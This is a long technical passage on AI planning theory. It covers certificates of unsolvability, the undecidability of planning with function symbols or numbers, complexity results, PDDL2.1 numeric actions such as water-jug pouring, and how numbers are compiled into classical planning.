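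The second method builds a proof directly from the original search, using statements of the form "every state in this set is at least x away from the goal". In tests on 1,827 problems without a heuristic, the ordinary planner solved 700, the certifying version wrote certificates for 620 of these, and the checker accepted 607. With the hmax heuristic, the figures were 793, 652 and 558. The planner solved more problems with hmax, but the checker accepted fewer certificates, because the proof has to justify the heuristic's estimate for every state that the search set aside. Writing certificates made the planner about ten times slower on average. Every certificate that the checker had time to finish was correct.

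VeriPB's overhead in other fields gives some idea of what to expect from the newer format. In *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach (2025)*, which concerns optimization over true-or-false variables, logging added a median of 10.7% to the solving time, but checking took a median of nearly six times the solving time. The proofs exposed nine occasions on which the commercial solver Gurobi had wrongly claimed an optimal result. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version) (2025)* reports a median logging overhead of 19%, though a tenth of the problems took more than 4.6 times as long with logging, and describes the checking as too slow for practical use.

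### Missing actions and unlimited numbers

Most of these proofs are about the grounded problem, the finite list of actions that a program has produced from the schemas. A bug in that program is more serious for these proofs than for ordinary planning. If the program mistakenly drops an action, a planner may fail to find a plan, but VAL still checks any plan it does find against the original files. A proof of unsolvability gets no such check, so it can be correct for the shortened list even though the original problem has a solution.

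In *Towards a Certifying Grounder*, Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026) call this a trust gap. Their grounder logs each step of the translation, and a separate checker confirms that the result is equivalent to the original. Checking took at most a small multiple of the grounding time. The tool works on general logical descriptions with finitely many objects, so using it with PDDL would require either a PDDL version of the tool or a trustworthy translation.

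Wang and Abdulaziz also rely on an unverified grounder, which they plan to verify. Their system certifies that no plan exists for problems with durations and whole-number variables, but only if it can work out a lowest and a highest value for every variable. Without such limits, no program can decide in every case whether a plan exists. The limits can be hard to find. In one of their examples, a counter goes up by one whenever someone lights a match. Nothing in that action stops the counter from rising forever, and it is limited only because each match burns once.

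Their system proved 75 of 397 benchmark problems unsolvable, with a limit of 30 minutes each. nuXmv, the best of the unverified tools in the comparison, proved 146. It looks for a general rule that relates the numbers, such as a limit on distance given the battery level, so it can avoid checking states one by one. Proofs about numbers are therefore possible, but a planner is no longer guaranteed to find one by exhausting a finite list of states.

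### Ruling out a forbidden state

The operator of an AI agent can use the same methods to check whether the agent could reach a forbidden state, by making that state the planner's goal. Suppose the agent moves a file between two servers, and the forbidden state is that neither server has the file. If the agent can delete the file at any time, a planner will find a one-step plan that reaches this state. The operator can then add a precondition that allows the agent to delete the file from one server only if the other has a copy.

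The set of states with at least one copy is now inductive, because copying never removes a copy and deleting always leaves one behind. The proof covers every sequence of actions the agent could choose from any state in the set, so the operator doesn't have to repeat it after each move.

The proof covers only the actions in the model. If the agent can also run arbitrary commands on the servers, or a colleague deletes a copy by hand, the file can still disappear. The operator has to block all other access to the files and make sure each schema matches what its tool does. If the copy command sometimes fails without reporting an error, the model will record a second copy that doesn't exist, and the agent will be allowed to delete the only real one.

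## The 1995 theorem on function symbols and the existence of plans

In the mid-1980s David Chapman, a master's student at MIT, wanted a reliable planner that he could use inside a larger program. In *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*, Chapman (1985) presented one called TWEAK and proved that it finds a plan whenever one exists. He also proved that each run of TWEAK either finds a plan, runs out of possibilities and reports failure, or builds longer and longer plans forever.

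A planner can run forever because of a weakness in the planner itself. One of Chapman's examples has only two atoms, both false at the start and both required at the end, and TWEAK builds an endless chain of steps for it. Two atoms allow only four states, so a program that records the states it has visited would soon find that there is no plan. Chapman wanted to know whether a better planner could always stop.

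### Chapman's two theorems

His answer uses Turing machines. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, with an endless tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite list of rules. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine in every case whether such a machine will halt.

Chapman showed how to turn any Turing machine into a planning problem. Atoms record the symbol on each square, the position of the head and the machine's internal state. Each rule becomes an action, and the goal is to reach the machine's halting state. A plan lists the machine's steps until it halts, so a plan exists exactly when the machine halts. A program that could always determine whether a plan exists could also determine whether any machine halts, which is impossible.

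Chapman himself pointed out a weakness in this theorem. The tape has no end, so the initial state needs infinitely many atoms to record the order of its squares. He left open whether planning is decidable when the initial state is finite. The answer wasn't obvious, because TWEAK's language has infinitely many constants (names of objects), and an action can introduce a new one by mentioning it only in its effects.

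He also proved that planning from a finite initial state is undecidable if the effects of actions are "a function of their input situation". The proof uses a machine with two counters, each holding a whole number. The machine can add one to a counter, subtract one or test for zero, which is enough to compute anything a Turing machine can.

Chapman's proof needs an endless supply of numbers for its counters. Some researchers took Chapman's phrase to mean conditional effects, such as "if the door is locked, unlock it, otherwise open it". In 1992, *When is Planning Decidable?*, by Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian, showed that the proof doesn't depend on conditional effects, because one can replace a conditional action with several ordinary ones, one for each combination of conditions.

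### What the theorem states

The 1995 article by Erol and colleagues gives the result in its final form:

- If the language has no function symbols and only finitely many constants, it is decidable whether a plan exists.
- If the language has function symbols, the question is only semidecidable. This is so even if no action deletes anything and every action has at most one precondition.

A question is semidecidable if some program always answers "yes" when that is the right answer but may run forever when the right answer is "no". In the decidable case, there are finitely many objects, so there are finitely many atoms and states, and an exhaustive search has to end.

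For the other case, imagine a robot on a staircase with no top. It climbs two stairs at a time, and the state records every stair it has visited:

```
climb(x)
  preconditions:  visited(x)
  delete:         nothing
  add:            visited(successor(successor(x)))
```

The robot starts at the bottom, so the initial state is visited(0). If the goal is to visit stair 4, written successor(successor(successor(successor(0)))), a planner soon finds the two-action plan. If the goal is to visit stair 1, there is no plan, and a planner that tries every plan of one action, then every plan of two actions and so on will keep reaching new stairs (2, 4, 6 and so on) forever.

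A person sees immediately that the robot only visits even-numbered stairs, and a programmer could add a test for this. The theorem allows such tests but rules out a single program that answers every problem correctly.

There is also no way to calculate from every problem how long a planner must search before it can safely answer "no". If there were, the planner could search for that long and then answer, and the question would be decidable. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that, even with function symbols, it remains decidable whether there is a plan of limited length. A planner can therefore correctly report that no plan of 50 steps or fewer exists, but this does not rule out a plan of 51 steps.

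### Plans as proofs

Erol and colleagues proved the undecidable case by showing that planning without delete effects is essentially the same as logic programming. A logic program is a list of facts and if-then rules, and running it means trying to prove a statement from them. The staircase becomes one fact and one rule, with the arrow meaning "if":

```
visited(0)
visited(successor(successor(X)))  ←  visited(X)
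```

Each action becomes one rule for every atom it adds, and the action's preconditions become the rule's conditions. Since no action deletes anything, an atom that becomes true stays true, and an action that becomes possible stays possible. The proof that the robot can visit stair 4 goes from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 4, and the plan has the same two steps. In general, a plan for a goal exists exactly when the goal can be proved from the logic program.

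Logicians already knew that logic programs with function symbols can carry out any computation, a result that *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) traces to Tärnlund's work in 1977. Therefore, no program can tell in every case whether a statement has a proof or, by the same reasoning, whether a planning problem with function symbols has a plan.

It may seem odd that actions that never delete anything can imitate a machine whose counters keep changing. The trick is to put the machine's whole situation into a single atom. Let config(q, x, y) mean that the machine has at some point been in internal state q with the numbers x and y in its counters. Three typical rules then look like this:

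```
add one:         config(q, x, y)             gives  config(r, successor(x), y)
subtract one:    config(r, successor(x), y)  gives  config(s, x, y)
test for zero:   config(s, 0, y)             gives  config(halt, 0, y)
```

Each rule of the machine is an action with one precondition and no delete effects. Atoms from earlier steps stay in the state, but they don't affect whether a plan exists. The goal is config(halt, x, y) for any x and y, and a plan exists exactly when the machine halts. The machine needs no other memory, because terms such as successor(successor(0)) can grow as large as necessary.

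The equivalence with logic programs fails if preconditions can be negative. Suppose one action rings a bell if the door is not open, another opens the door if it is unlocked, and the door starts out closed and unlocked. A planner can ring the bell first. In a logic program, however, "not open" means that the door cannot be proved open. Here it can be, so the program does not derive that the bell can ring. Planning with negative preconditions is still undecidable, because it includes all the problems that don't use them.

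### Exceptions to the theorem

In February 1985, the same year as Chapman's report, John McCarthy conjectured in a short note, *Decidable problems as an AI tool*, that all the planning problems researchers had considered so far belonged to decidable domains, with decision procedures easy enough to serve as problem solvers. His conjecture is compatible with Chapman's theorems, since a class of problems can be undecidable even if every problem in it that anyone cares about is easy.

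Erol and colleagues describe one group of decidable problems that may contain function symbols. The actions must have no delete effects or negative preconditions. It must also be possible to give every atom a whole-number level so that each action adds only atoms of a higher level than its preconditions. Finally, the level of the atoms that could satisfy the goal must have an upper limit.

The staircase meets these conditions if the level of each atom is the number of its stair. To check whether the robot can visit stair 7, a program can work backwards. The robot must have come from 5, before that from 3, and before that from 1, and no action leads to stair 1. The levels fall at every step, so the search ends and shows that the robot can't visit stair 7. Not every counter machine meets the conditions. If one rule adds one to a counter and another subtracts one, two atoms can each lead to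 the other, and no choice of levels fits both rules.

With a finite initial state, infinitely many constants and no function symbols, planning is undecidable if actions can have delete effects or negative preconditions, and decidable if they have neither. This answers Chapman's open question. In the decidable case, all the constants that the problem doesn't mention behave alike, so one constant can stand in for all of them. A negative precondition such as "x is not yet in use" prevents this, because it can force the planner to use a new constant each time it applies the action.

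Actions that create objects raise a more recent version of the problem. *Planning with Object Creation* (Corrêa, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a delivery company that doesn't know how many trucks to buy. In standard PDDL, the modeler has to list every truck in advance. If they list 1,000 to be safe and the best plan uses 11, the planner has to handle 989 useless objects. The paper extends PDDL so that a "buy" action can add a new truck to the state. This made models simpler and the planner faster, but it also made plan existence semidecidable. Limiting the number of objects in any one state makes it decidable again, even though infinitely many states remain possible.

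Corrêa (2025) showed in *Delete-Free Planning with Object Creation is Undecidable* that removing delete effects doesn't make planning with object creation decidable. An object that an action creates has to be new, so a stand-in can't replace it. This is a practical problem for planners like FF, which estimate the distance to the goal by ignoring delete effects. With object creation, calculating that estimate may never finish. Corrêa suggests, as one remedy, treating all created objects as the same object in the calculation.

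### The price of decidability

A decidable question can still be extremely hard. Computer scientists sort questions into classes by the time or memory that a program needs as the input grows:

- **P**: the time grows polynomially, for example with the square or cube of the input's size.
- **NP**: every "yes" answer has a proof of polynomial length that a program can check in polynomial time.
- **PSPACE**: the memory grows polynomially, but the program may take much longer than polynomial time.
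- **EXPTIME, NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE**: the same three limits, but exponential instead of polynomial.

Each class contains the ones before it. A question is complete for a class if it is one of the hardest in that class.

In *On the Complexity of Domain-Independent Planning*, Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian worked out how hard it is to tell whether a planning problem in a function-free language has a plan. The difficulty depends on what actions can contain and on whether the action schemas are part of the input. In the propositional case, the schemas have no parameters, so the input lists every action separately.

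| Actions may have | Schemas part of the input | Schemas fixed in advance | Propositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete effects | EXPSPACE-complete | in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
| negative preconditions but no delete effects | NEXPTIME-complete | in NP | NP-complete |
| neither | EXPTIME-complete | in P | in P |

Tom Bylander proved the propositional results in the table. If actions have at most one precondition, no negative preconditions and no delete effects, the EXPTIME-complete entry becomes PSPACE-complete. When function symbols are allowed, the same restrictions do not affect decidability.

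The gap between the first two columns comes from the number of parameters. The drive schema in the two-vehicle problem has five, so without types its nine objects gave 9⁵ = 59,049 actions. A tenth object would raise this to 100,000. Each added parameter would instead multiply the total by nine, so a sixth would raise it to 531,441. The number of actions therefore grows polynomially with the number of objects if the schemas are fixed, but it can grow exponentially if the schemas are part of the input, because the number of parameters can then grow too.

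The number of states grows even faster. A relation with ten arguments and two possible objects for each gives 1,024 atoms, which allow 2¹⁰²⁴ states, a number with 309 digits.

Most planner users write a domain once and then solve many problems in it, so the middle column is the relevant one for them. It gives an upper bound on the worst case, and some domains are much easier. For example, a planner can rearrange stacks of toy blocks by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up.

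General restrictions help less. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proves that the propositional question remains PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) reports that with at most one precondition and one effect the question is NP-hard, but nobody knows whether it is NP-complete.

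Bylander also explains how a program can answer the question with so little memory. In the two-vehicle problem, 14 atoms allow 16,384 states, and a plan never needs to visit the same state twice. The program picks a halfway state and checks whether it can get from the start to that state in at most 8,192 steps, and from there to the goal in at most 8,192 more. It splits each half in the same way until only single steps are left. This takes about 14 levels of splitting, so the program needs to store only about 14 states at a time, and never the whole plan. It may have to try every state as the halfway point at every level, so it can take a very long time.

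### Checking a plan and deciding whether one exists

A validator can still check plans that contain function symbols. To check the plan climb(0), climb(successor(successor(0))), it has to track only three atoms, those for stairs 0, 2 and 4, even though the staircase is infinite. For any finite plan that starts from a finite state, the validator has to track only finitely many atoms.

With function symbols, a planner's search is no longer guaranteed to end, so the planner can't always answer "no" when no plan exists. Certificates of unsolvability can't fully fix this. If every unsolvable problem had a finite proof that a program could check, a planner could alternate between trying the next plan and trying the next proof until one succeeded. Plan existence would then be decidable, which the theorem rules out. Some unsolvable problems must therefore have no such proof, whichever proof system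 the planner uses.

Function-free planning keeps the guarantee, but a validator has to check every step, and some plans are too long for that to be practical. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with d discs takes 2ᵈ − 1 moves, and this exponential growth is the worst case for propositional planning.

When the action schemas are part of the input, the shortest plans can be much longer. *The Universal PDDL Domain* (2024) cites a family of problems whose shortest plans have 2^(2^(n−1)) steps, although the description grows only slightly faster than n. For n = 8 that is about 3 × 10³⁸ steps, which would take a validator about 10²² years to check at a billion steps per second.

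Erol and colleagues point out a strange consequence of such plans. With delete effects and with schemas in the input, it is easier to tell whether there is a plan of at most k steps, which is NEXPTIME-complete, than to tell whether there is any plan at all, which is EXPSPACE-complete. The number k has to fit into the input, and a number with n binary digits is less than 2ⁿ. The limit therefore excludes the very longest plans, which make the general question so hard.

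Very long plans probably also occur in problems that theorists didn't construct. If every solvable problem in a domain had a plan of polynomial length, that plan could be checked quickly, so plan existence would be in NP. *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026) applies this argument to Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing crates. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so unless NP and PSPACE are the same class, some solvable puzzles have no solution of polynomial length.

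In a function-free domain with fixed schemas, one can calculate a maximum length for the shortest plan. With m objects, a relation with k places gives m^k atoms, which allow 2^(m^k) states, and *The Universal PDDL Domain* takes that number as the limit on steps. With function symbols, no program can calculate such a limit for every problem.

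## Water jugs: adding numbers to the planning language

The 2002 planning competition, for which Fox and Long designed PDDL2.1, was the first to use numbers. One of their examples is an action that empties one jug into another. With the parameters renamed, Fox and Long write it like this:

```
(:action pour
  :parameters (?from ?to - jug)
  :precondition (>= (- (capacity ?to) (amount ?to)) (amount ?from))
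  :effect (and (assign (amount ?from) 0)
               (increase (amount ?to) (amount ?from))))
```

Here, amount and capacity are functions that give a number for each jug. Every operator comes before its arguments, so the precondition means that the second jug has enough free space to hold everything in the first. The effects set the first jug's amount to zero and add its contents to the second.

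Suppose that there are three jugs, with these figures in litres:

| Jug | Capacity | Amount at the start | Amount in the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| large | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| medium | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| small | 3 | 3 | any |

A two-step plan achieves the goal:

```
1. pour(medium, large)
2. pour(small, medium)
```

In step 1, the large jug has room for 8 − 2 = 6 litres, so the four litres from the medium jug fit. The large jug then holds six litres and the medium jug is empty. In step 2, the medium jug has room for five litres, so the three from the small jug fit, and the goal holds. If the steps are swapped, a validator rejects the plan because the medium jug has room for only one of the three litres from the small jug.

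A validator has to apply the two effects together. If it applied them in the order written, it would set the medium jug's amount to zero and then add that zero to the large jug, losing four litres. PDDL2.1 avoids this by calculating every new value from the state before the action.

Grounding the schema with three jugs gives nine actions, including three that pour a jug into itself. At the start, the precondition of pour(large, large) holds because the large jug contains two litres and has room for six more. The action's effects would both set the amount in the jug to zero and increase it by two. For atoms, STRIPS resolves such conflicts by applying additions after deletions. PDDL2.1 has no such rule for numbers, so it treats the action as invalid.

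An atom missing from the initial state is false, but a missing number is undefined rather than zero, and no comparison with an undefined number is satisfied. If the writer forgets to give the large jug's capacity, no valid plan can pour anything into that jug.

### Numbers as values of objects

A plan for the jugs never mentions an amount. The action pour(medium, large) names two jugs, and the state determines how much water moves. This is the compromise at the centre of PDDL2.1: a function can take objects and return a number, but numbers can't be arguments of predicates or actions, and functions can't return objects. The language therefore allows the condition amount(small) ≥ 2 but excludes all of these:

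- holds(small, 2), where a number is an argument of a predicate
- pour(medium, large, 1.5), where a number is an argument of an action
- onTopOf(A), where a function returns a block

The ban on numeric arguments keeps grounding finite, so three jugs give nine pour actions however much water they hold. Fox and Long also give a philosophical reason for the ban. In their view, the world contains finitely many objects, and numbers exist only as values of those objects' attributes, such as the amount of water in a jug.

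They left out object-valued functions because these would make some statements hard to interpret. A program can replace the goal "every jug is empty" with one test for each of the three jugs, but if functions could return new objects, the list of tests might never end. Moving objects could also make statements false unexpectedly. Suppose block B is on A and B is red, so "the block on top of A is red" is true. If a robot replaces B with a blue block, the statement becomes false, even though no block has changed colour.

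Numbers make some descriptions much shorter. In Fox and Long's numeric version of the truck and car problem, the drive action no longer needs parameters for the fuel levels before and after the trip, so grounding gives 32 actions instead of 288. Both vehicles start with 100 units of fuel, and each road has its own cost:

| Road | Fuel required |
|---|---|
| Rome to Paris | 35 |
| Rome to Berlin | 40 |
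| Berlin to Paris | 40 |
| Paris to Berlin | 40 |
| Berlin to Rome | 30 |
| Rome to Madrid | 50 |

The truck's route through Berlin, which was impossible with half a tank and three fuel levels, is now valid and leaves the truck with 20 units. The car still can't get to Madrid, because it reaches Rome with 30 units and needs 50. The fuel requirements are still unrealistic, but correcting them would only require changing the numbers.

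The problem can also include a rule for ranking plans, which here is to minimize the total fuel used. Driving the truck straight to Paris and the car to Rome uses 105 units, and sending the truck through Berlin raises this to 150.

The ban on numeric arguments excludes fewer actions than one might expect. A classic puzzle asks for exactly four litres, using a tap, a five-litre jug and a three-litre jug. It needs an action that tops up one jug from another and leaves the rest behind. PDDL2.1 can express this, because the amount to pour is the free space in the second jug, which the state determines. One solution has six steps:

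1. Fill the five-litre jug.
2. Top up the three-litre jug from it, leaving two litres.
3. Empty the three-litre jug.
4. Pour the two litres into it.
5. Fill the five-litre jug again.
6. Top up the three-litre jug, which takes one litre and leaves four.

The language can't express an action that pours any amount the planner chooses. Planning for robots and machines often requires such choices, as well as amounts that change during an action.

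### A computer program as a planning problem

Fox and Long kept the list of actions finite, but this doesn't make the number of states finite, because each state now includes numbers that can grow without limit. In 2002, Malte Helmert proved that planning with PDDL2.1's numbers is undecidable. His proof turns counter programs, like the two-counter machines in Chapman's report, into planning problems. Here is a small counter program with two registers, a and b, that each hold a whole number:

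```
1. if b = 0, go to line 3; otherwise subtract 1 from b and go to line 2
2. add 1 to a and go to line 1
3. halt
```

The program moves the contents of b into a, one unit at a time. In the planning problem, each register becomes a numeric variable, and an atom records the current line. The problem has three actions:

```
subtract
  preconditions:  line(1), b > 0
  effects:        b decreases by 1, line(2) replaces line(1)

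add
  preconditions:  line(2)
  effects:        a increases by 1, line(1) replaces line(2)

stop
  preconditions:  line(1), b = 0
  effects:        line(3) replaces line(1)
```

The goal is line(3). If a starts at 4 and b at 2, the only plan is subtract, add, subtract, add, stop, and a ends at 6. Exactly one action is possible at each point until the program halts, so any plan must follow the program's run from start to finish. A plan therefore exists if and only if the program halts.

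If line 2 adds 2 to b instead of adding 1 to a, each round takes one unit from b and puts back two, so b keeps growing and the program never halts. There is no plan, but a planner that records visited states will search forever because it never reaches the same state twice. As with Chapman's counter machines, no program can determine for every two-register program whether it halts, so no planner can always determine whether a numeric planning problem has a plan.

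The actions in this proof only add or subtract one, the preconditions only compare a register with zero, and the goal doesn't involve numbers. Planning therefore remains undecidable even without multiplication or conditions that combine several variables. *Structurally Restricted Fragments of Numeric Planning* makes the same point about a language where each numeric condition involves one variable and each effect adds a constant.

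Optimization has a related problem. Suppose the goal is to deliver a parcel with as much fuel left as possible, and the writer adds a refuelling action but forgets to limit the tank's capacity. Refuelling once more would then improve any plan, so there is no best plan. Fox and Long point out that no program can detect this kind of mistake in every case, because doing so is at least as hard as planning.

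Allowing numeric tests only in the goal, and not in preconditions, does help. Lauer, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *PSPACE Planning With Expressivity Beyond STRIPS* that planning is then PSPACE-complete, the same as ordinary propositional planning, if each numeric effect adds, subtracts or assigns a constant. Helmert had already shown that this case is decidable.

To see why, suppose that a van can make round trips of five or three kilometres from its depot, and the goal is to be at the depot after exactly 14 kilometres. No action depends on the distance so far, so the order of the trips doesn't matter. The planner only has to find whole numbers that solve

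5x + 3y = 14

where x is the number of five-kilometre trips and y the number of three-kilometre trips. One long trip and three short ones solve it. For a goal of seven kilometres, the equation has no solution in whole numbers of zero or more, and the planner can correctly report that no plan exists. The general method also finds a route through the ordinary states and then solves equations for the number of times to repeat each loop.

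This language can still express things that classical planning can't, such as a requirement that a trader make exactly as many sales as purchases, with no maximum for either. But it can't express the pour action, which has to test whether there is enough room in the jug. For problems with such tests, the usual way to restore decidability is to give every number a finite range of possible values.

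### The Collatz problem in four kinds of action

Helmert's result left open how few variables are enough to make planning undecidable. *Planning over Integers* (Gnad, Helmert and colleagues, 2023) showed that two numeric variables and one propositional variable are enough, even in a language where an action can only compare a number with a constant and add a constant to it.

They first showed how to build other operations from these. To set y to 3x, for example, one action repeatedly moves a unit from x into a temporary variable, the buffer, until x is zero. A second action then moves the units back one at a time, adding 3 to y for each. If x starts at 4, it ends at 4 and y ends at 12. A control variable blocks all other actions until the calculation is complete. The description is short, but the plan can be very long, since multiplying a million by 3 takes about two million actions.

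Gnad and colleagues used the same technique to encode the Collatz problem. The problem concerns sequences that start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve the current number if it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 3, this gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Lothar Collatz conjectured that the sequence reaches 1 from every starting number, and this was still a famous unsolved problem when the paper appeared.

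The encoding has a number x, a buffer and a control variable. This is how it gets from 3 to 10:

| Action | x | Buffer | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 3 | 0 | free |
| subtract 2 from x and add 1 to the buffer | 1 | 1 | free |
| record that the remainder is 1, and triple it | 3 | 1 | odd |
| remove 1 from the buffer and add 6 to x | 9 | 0 | odd |
| add 1 to x | 10 | 0 | free |

The planner repeats the subtraction until x is 0 or 1, which shows whether the number was even or odd. Each unit in the buffer represents a 2 that the planner subtracted from x. If the number was odd, the planner has to add 6 back to x for each unit, because the rule triples the number. If it was even, the planner adds back 1 for each unit, which halves the number. The goal is for x to be 1, the buffer to be empty and the control variable to be free. Starting from 3, the shortest plan has 60 actions.

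If the Collatz conjecture is true, this problem has a plan for every starting number. Planning would still be undecidable because of a more general family of functions, which choose the rule to apply to a number by its remainder after division by some number p. In 1987, John Conway proved that for one such function, no program can tell for every starting number whether the sequence reaches 1. The same kinds of action can encode that function, so planning is undecidable even if the actions stay the same and only the starting number changes.

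The count of three variables treats the control variable as one, even though it needs a value for each remainder and another for "free". Replacing it would take several true-or-false atoms. If we count the same way, Helmert's method would also need only three variables, because a single variable could hold the current line number of a two-register program.

### Two numbers and no atoms

Helmert had also shown that planning is decidable with a single numeric variable and no atoms, and undecidable with three numeric variables. Helal and Lakemeyer (2025) proved the two-variable case decidable in *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable*. Their result covers whole numbers, effects that add constants, and preconditions that are linear inequalities, such as x + 2y ≥ 5.

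With two numbers, a state is a point on a grid and an action is an arrow of fixed length and direction. Each precondition corresponds to a straight line across the grid, and the action is possible on only one side of it. The lines divide the grid into finitely many regions, and the same actions are possible everywhere within a region.

A small variation on one of Helal and Lakemeyer's examples shows how this helps. Suppose a tank contains x litres and a jug contains y, with no limit on either. Both start empty. The action fill adds two litres to the jug but is possible only while the tank is empty. The action tip moves one litre from the jug to the tank. Can the tank end up with exactly seven litres while the jug is empty?

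An ordinary search might never finish, because the jug can hold 2, 4, 6 or any other even number of litres before the first tip. Helal and Lakemeyer's algorithm moves from region to region instead of from state to state:

1. At (0, 0), only fill is possible. It leads to (0, 2), in the region where the tank is empty and the jug is not.
2. In this region, fill can happen any number of times before a tip leads out. The possible exits are (1, 1), (1, 3), (1, 5) and so on.
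3. From each of these points, only tip is possible, and it can continue until the jug is empty. The exits are (2, 0), (4, 0), (6, 0) and so on.
4. In the last region, where the jug is empty and the tank is not, no action is possible, so the search ends.

The exits in steps 2 and 3 form arithmetic progressions, sequences that grow by the same amount each time. The algorithm stores each progression as a starting point, an increment and a number of repetitions, even if it contains infinitely many states. It finds that (7, 0) isn't in the progression that starts at (2, 0) and grows by (2, 0), so there is no plan. States that aren't exits, such as (3, 1), require a separate calculation within their region, which Helal and Lakemeyer show is also decidable.

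Proving that the search always ends is harder. If a sequence of actions can repeat forever within a region, as fill can in the example, the exits along one edge of the region are evenly spaced, say d points apart. Once the algorithm finds one exit, it also has the points d, 2d, 3d and so on beyond it. Division by d leaves only d possible remainders, and for each of them only finitely many earlier points can be missing. The algorithm therefore completes the edge after finitely many steps.

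Paths that keep circling through the regions and returning to the same edge need a different argument. If every circuit ends farther out, the search can stop once it has passed the goal. If some circuits end farther out and others farther in, the progressions eventually overlap and the algorithm can merge them. The paper only sketches this last part of the proof.

The argument fails with one more variable, even if that variable has only a few possible values. Each value adds another copy of the grid, and two progressions on different copies never meet, so the algorithm can't merge them. The Collatz encoding depends on such a variable. It uses both of its numbers for the arithmetic, so the control variable has to store whether the original number was even or odd.

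Few realistic tasks can be described with two numeric variables alone. Helal and Lakemeyer note that their algorithm can also search for plans when there are more variables. Any plan it finds is still correct, but the algorithm may fail to find one or run forever.

### Checking the arithmetic

As with function symbols, a validator can still check a given plan. A plan with 60 actions passes through only 61 states, however large the numbers in them are.

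The calculation still has to be accurate. Suppose three cups each hold 0.1 litres of water, and a plan pours them one by one into an empty 0.3-litre jug. The plan is valid because the last cup fills the jug exactly. But most programs store such numbers in binary with limited precision, and neither 0.1 nor 0.3 has an exact binary form. Before the last step, a typical program would calculate the free space as 0.09999999999999998 litres, slightly less than the 0.1 litres in the cup, and so reject the plan.

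For the 2002 competition, Fox and Long dealt with this by accepting numeric conditions that were true to within a small tolerance. A tolerance of 0.01 litres solves the problem with the cups, but it also accepts the same plan for a jug that holds only 0.295 litres, which would overflow. They considered this reasonable because a model only approximates the world. They also noted, as an unsolved problem, that small differences can add up. For example, 1.00 counts as equal to 1.01, and 1.01 to 1.02, but 1.00 doesn't count as equal to 1.02.

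Exact fractions avoid the need for a tolerance if actions are instantaneous and use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The free space before the last cup is 3/10 − 2/10 = 1/10, which is exactly enough. However, the fractions can get longer with every step. If actions only add constants, the growth is negligible. If they multiply variables by constants or add variables together, the number of digits grows at most in proportion to the length of the plan.

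Multiplying variables by each other is much worse. PDDL2.1 has an effect called scale-up that multiplies a variable by any expression, including the variable itself. An action that scales x up by x squares it. If x starts at 2, it becomes 4, then 16, then 256, and after n steps it is

2^(2ⁿ)

After ten steps the number has 309 digits and is too large for the format that most programs use for decimals. After 40 steps, writing it in binary would take about 137 gigabytes, even though the plan is only 40 short lines. Fox and Long call checking tractable for plans without continuous change. That is right if each arithmetic operation counts as one step, but an exact validator also needs time and memory to process and store the digits.

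Numbers can also make it easy to prove that no plan exists. The three jugs start with nine litres in total, but a goal of eight litres in the large jug and two in the medium one would require ten litres. The proof uses the set of all states in which the amounts add up to nine and none is negative. The initial state is in this set, no goal state is, and no pour action leads out of it. The set is an inductive certificate like the one for the car and Madrid, and a checker can confirm it with a little algebra, even though it contains infinitely many states if amounts can be fractions. As with function symbols, though, some unsolvable problems have no certificate that a given checker can confirm.

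## Rewriting numbers, arrays and functions for planners that handle only true and false

None of the three jugs can hold more than eight litres. If water also moves only in whole litres, there are nine possible amounts, and a writer can turn them into named objects, n0 to n8. The pour action then needs no arithmetic:

```
pour(from, to, x, y, z)
  preconditions:  amount(from, x), amount(to, y),
                  sum(x, y, z), fits(to, z)
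  delete:         amount(from, x), amount(to, y)
  add:            amount(from, n0), amount(to, z)
```

Here x and y are the amounts in the two jugs before pouring, and z is the amount in the second jug afterwards. The planner can't add, so the description has to include an addition table of atoms such as sum(n4, n2, n6). Another list of atoms gives the amounts that fit into each jug. The two-step plan from the numeric version still works, but its first step now has to name three amounts, just as each line of the truck's plan had to name two fuel levels. That step becomes pour(medium, large, n4, n2, n6).

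The addition table is the expensive part. If the amounts go from 0 to n, then 0 pairs with n + 1 numbers, 1 pairs with n numbers, and so on down to n, which pairs only with 0. The total is

(n + 1)(n + 2) / 2

This gives 45 facts for the jugs and 501,501 for n = 1000. Measuring the eight litres in millilitres requires about 32 million facts. The number of actions also grows. Even in whole litres, the six ways to pour from one jug into another become 152 actions.

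A smaller description would list only the order of the amounts, which takes n facts, and each action would move one unit. Pouring 1,000 units would then take at least 1,000 steps.

### Keeping both the description and the plan short

In *On the Compilability of Bounded Numeric Planning* (2023), Gigante and Scala studied problems in which every numeric variable is a whole number with a minimum and a maximum. They proved that a program can rewrite any such problem as a classical one whose description is only polynomially larger and whose plans have the same length. The classical language needs two features that basic STRIPS lacks: conditions that combine atoms with "and", "or" and "not", and conditional effects, which happen only if some condition holds when the action starts.

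The method stores each number in binary, with one atom for each digit. An action that changes the number has two conditional effects for each digit, one that sets it to 1 if a formula about the old digits is true and one that sets it to 0 otherwise. The formulas stay reasonably short because any expression built from additions and multiplications has an equivalent logical formula of polynomial size. One more atom becomes true if a result is too large or too small for the available digits, and the goal requires this atom to be false.

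"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of digits. The number 1,000 needs ten atoms for its binary digits and an eleventh for its sign. The addition table also keeps plans short, but its size depends on the number itself, so each extra binary digit makes the table roughly four times as large.

In pure STRIPS, an action has the same effects in every state, but the result of an addition depends on the state. The writer therefore needs either a separate action for each combination of values or several steps for each addition. Gigante and Scala proved that this problem is unavoidable by showing that numbers can replace the two extra features. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then

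- "p and q" becomes p × q
- "not p" becomes 1 − p
- "p or q" becomes 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

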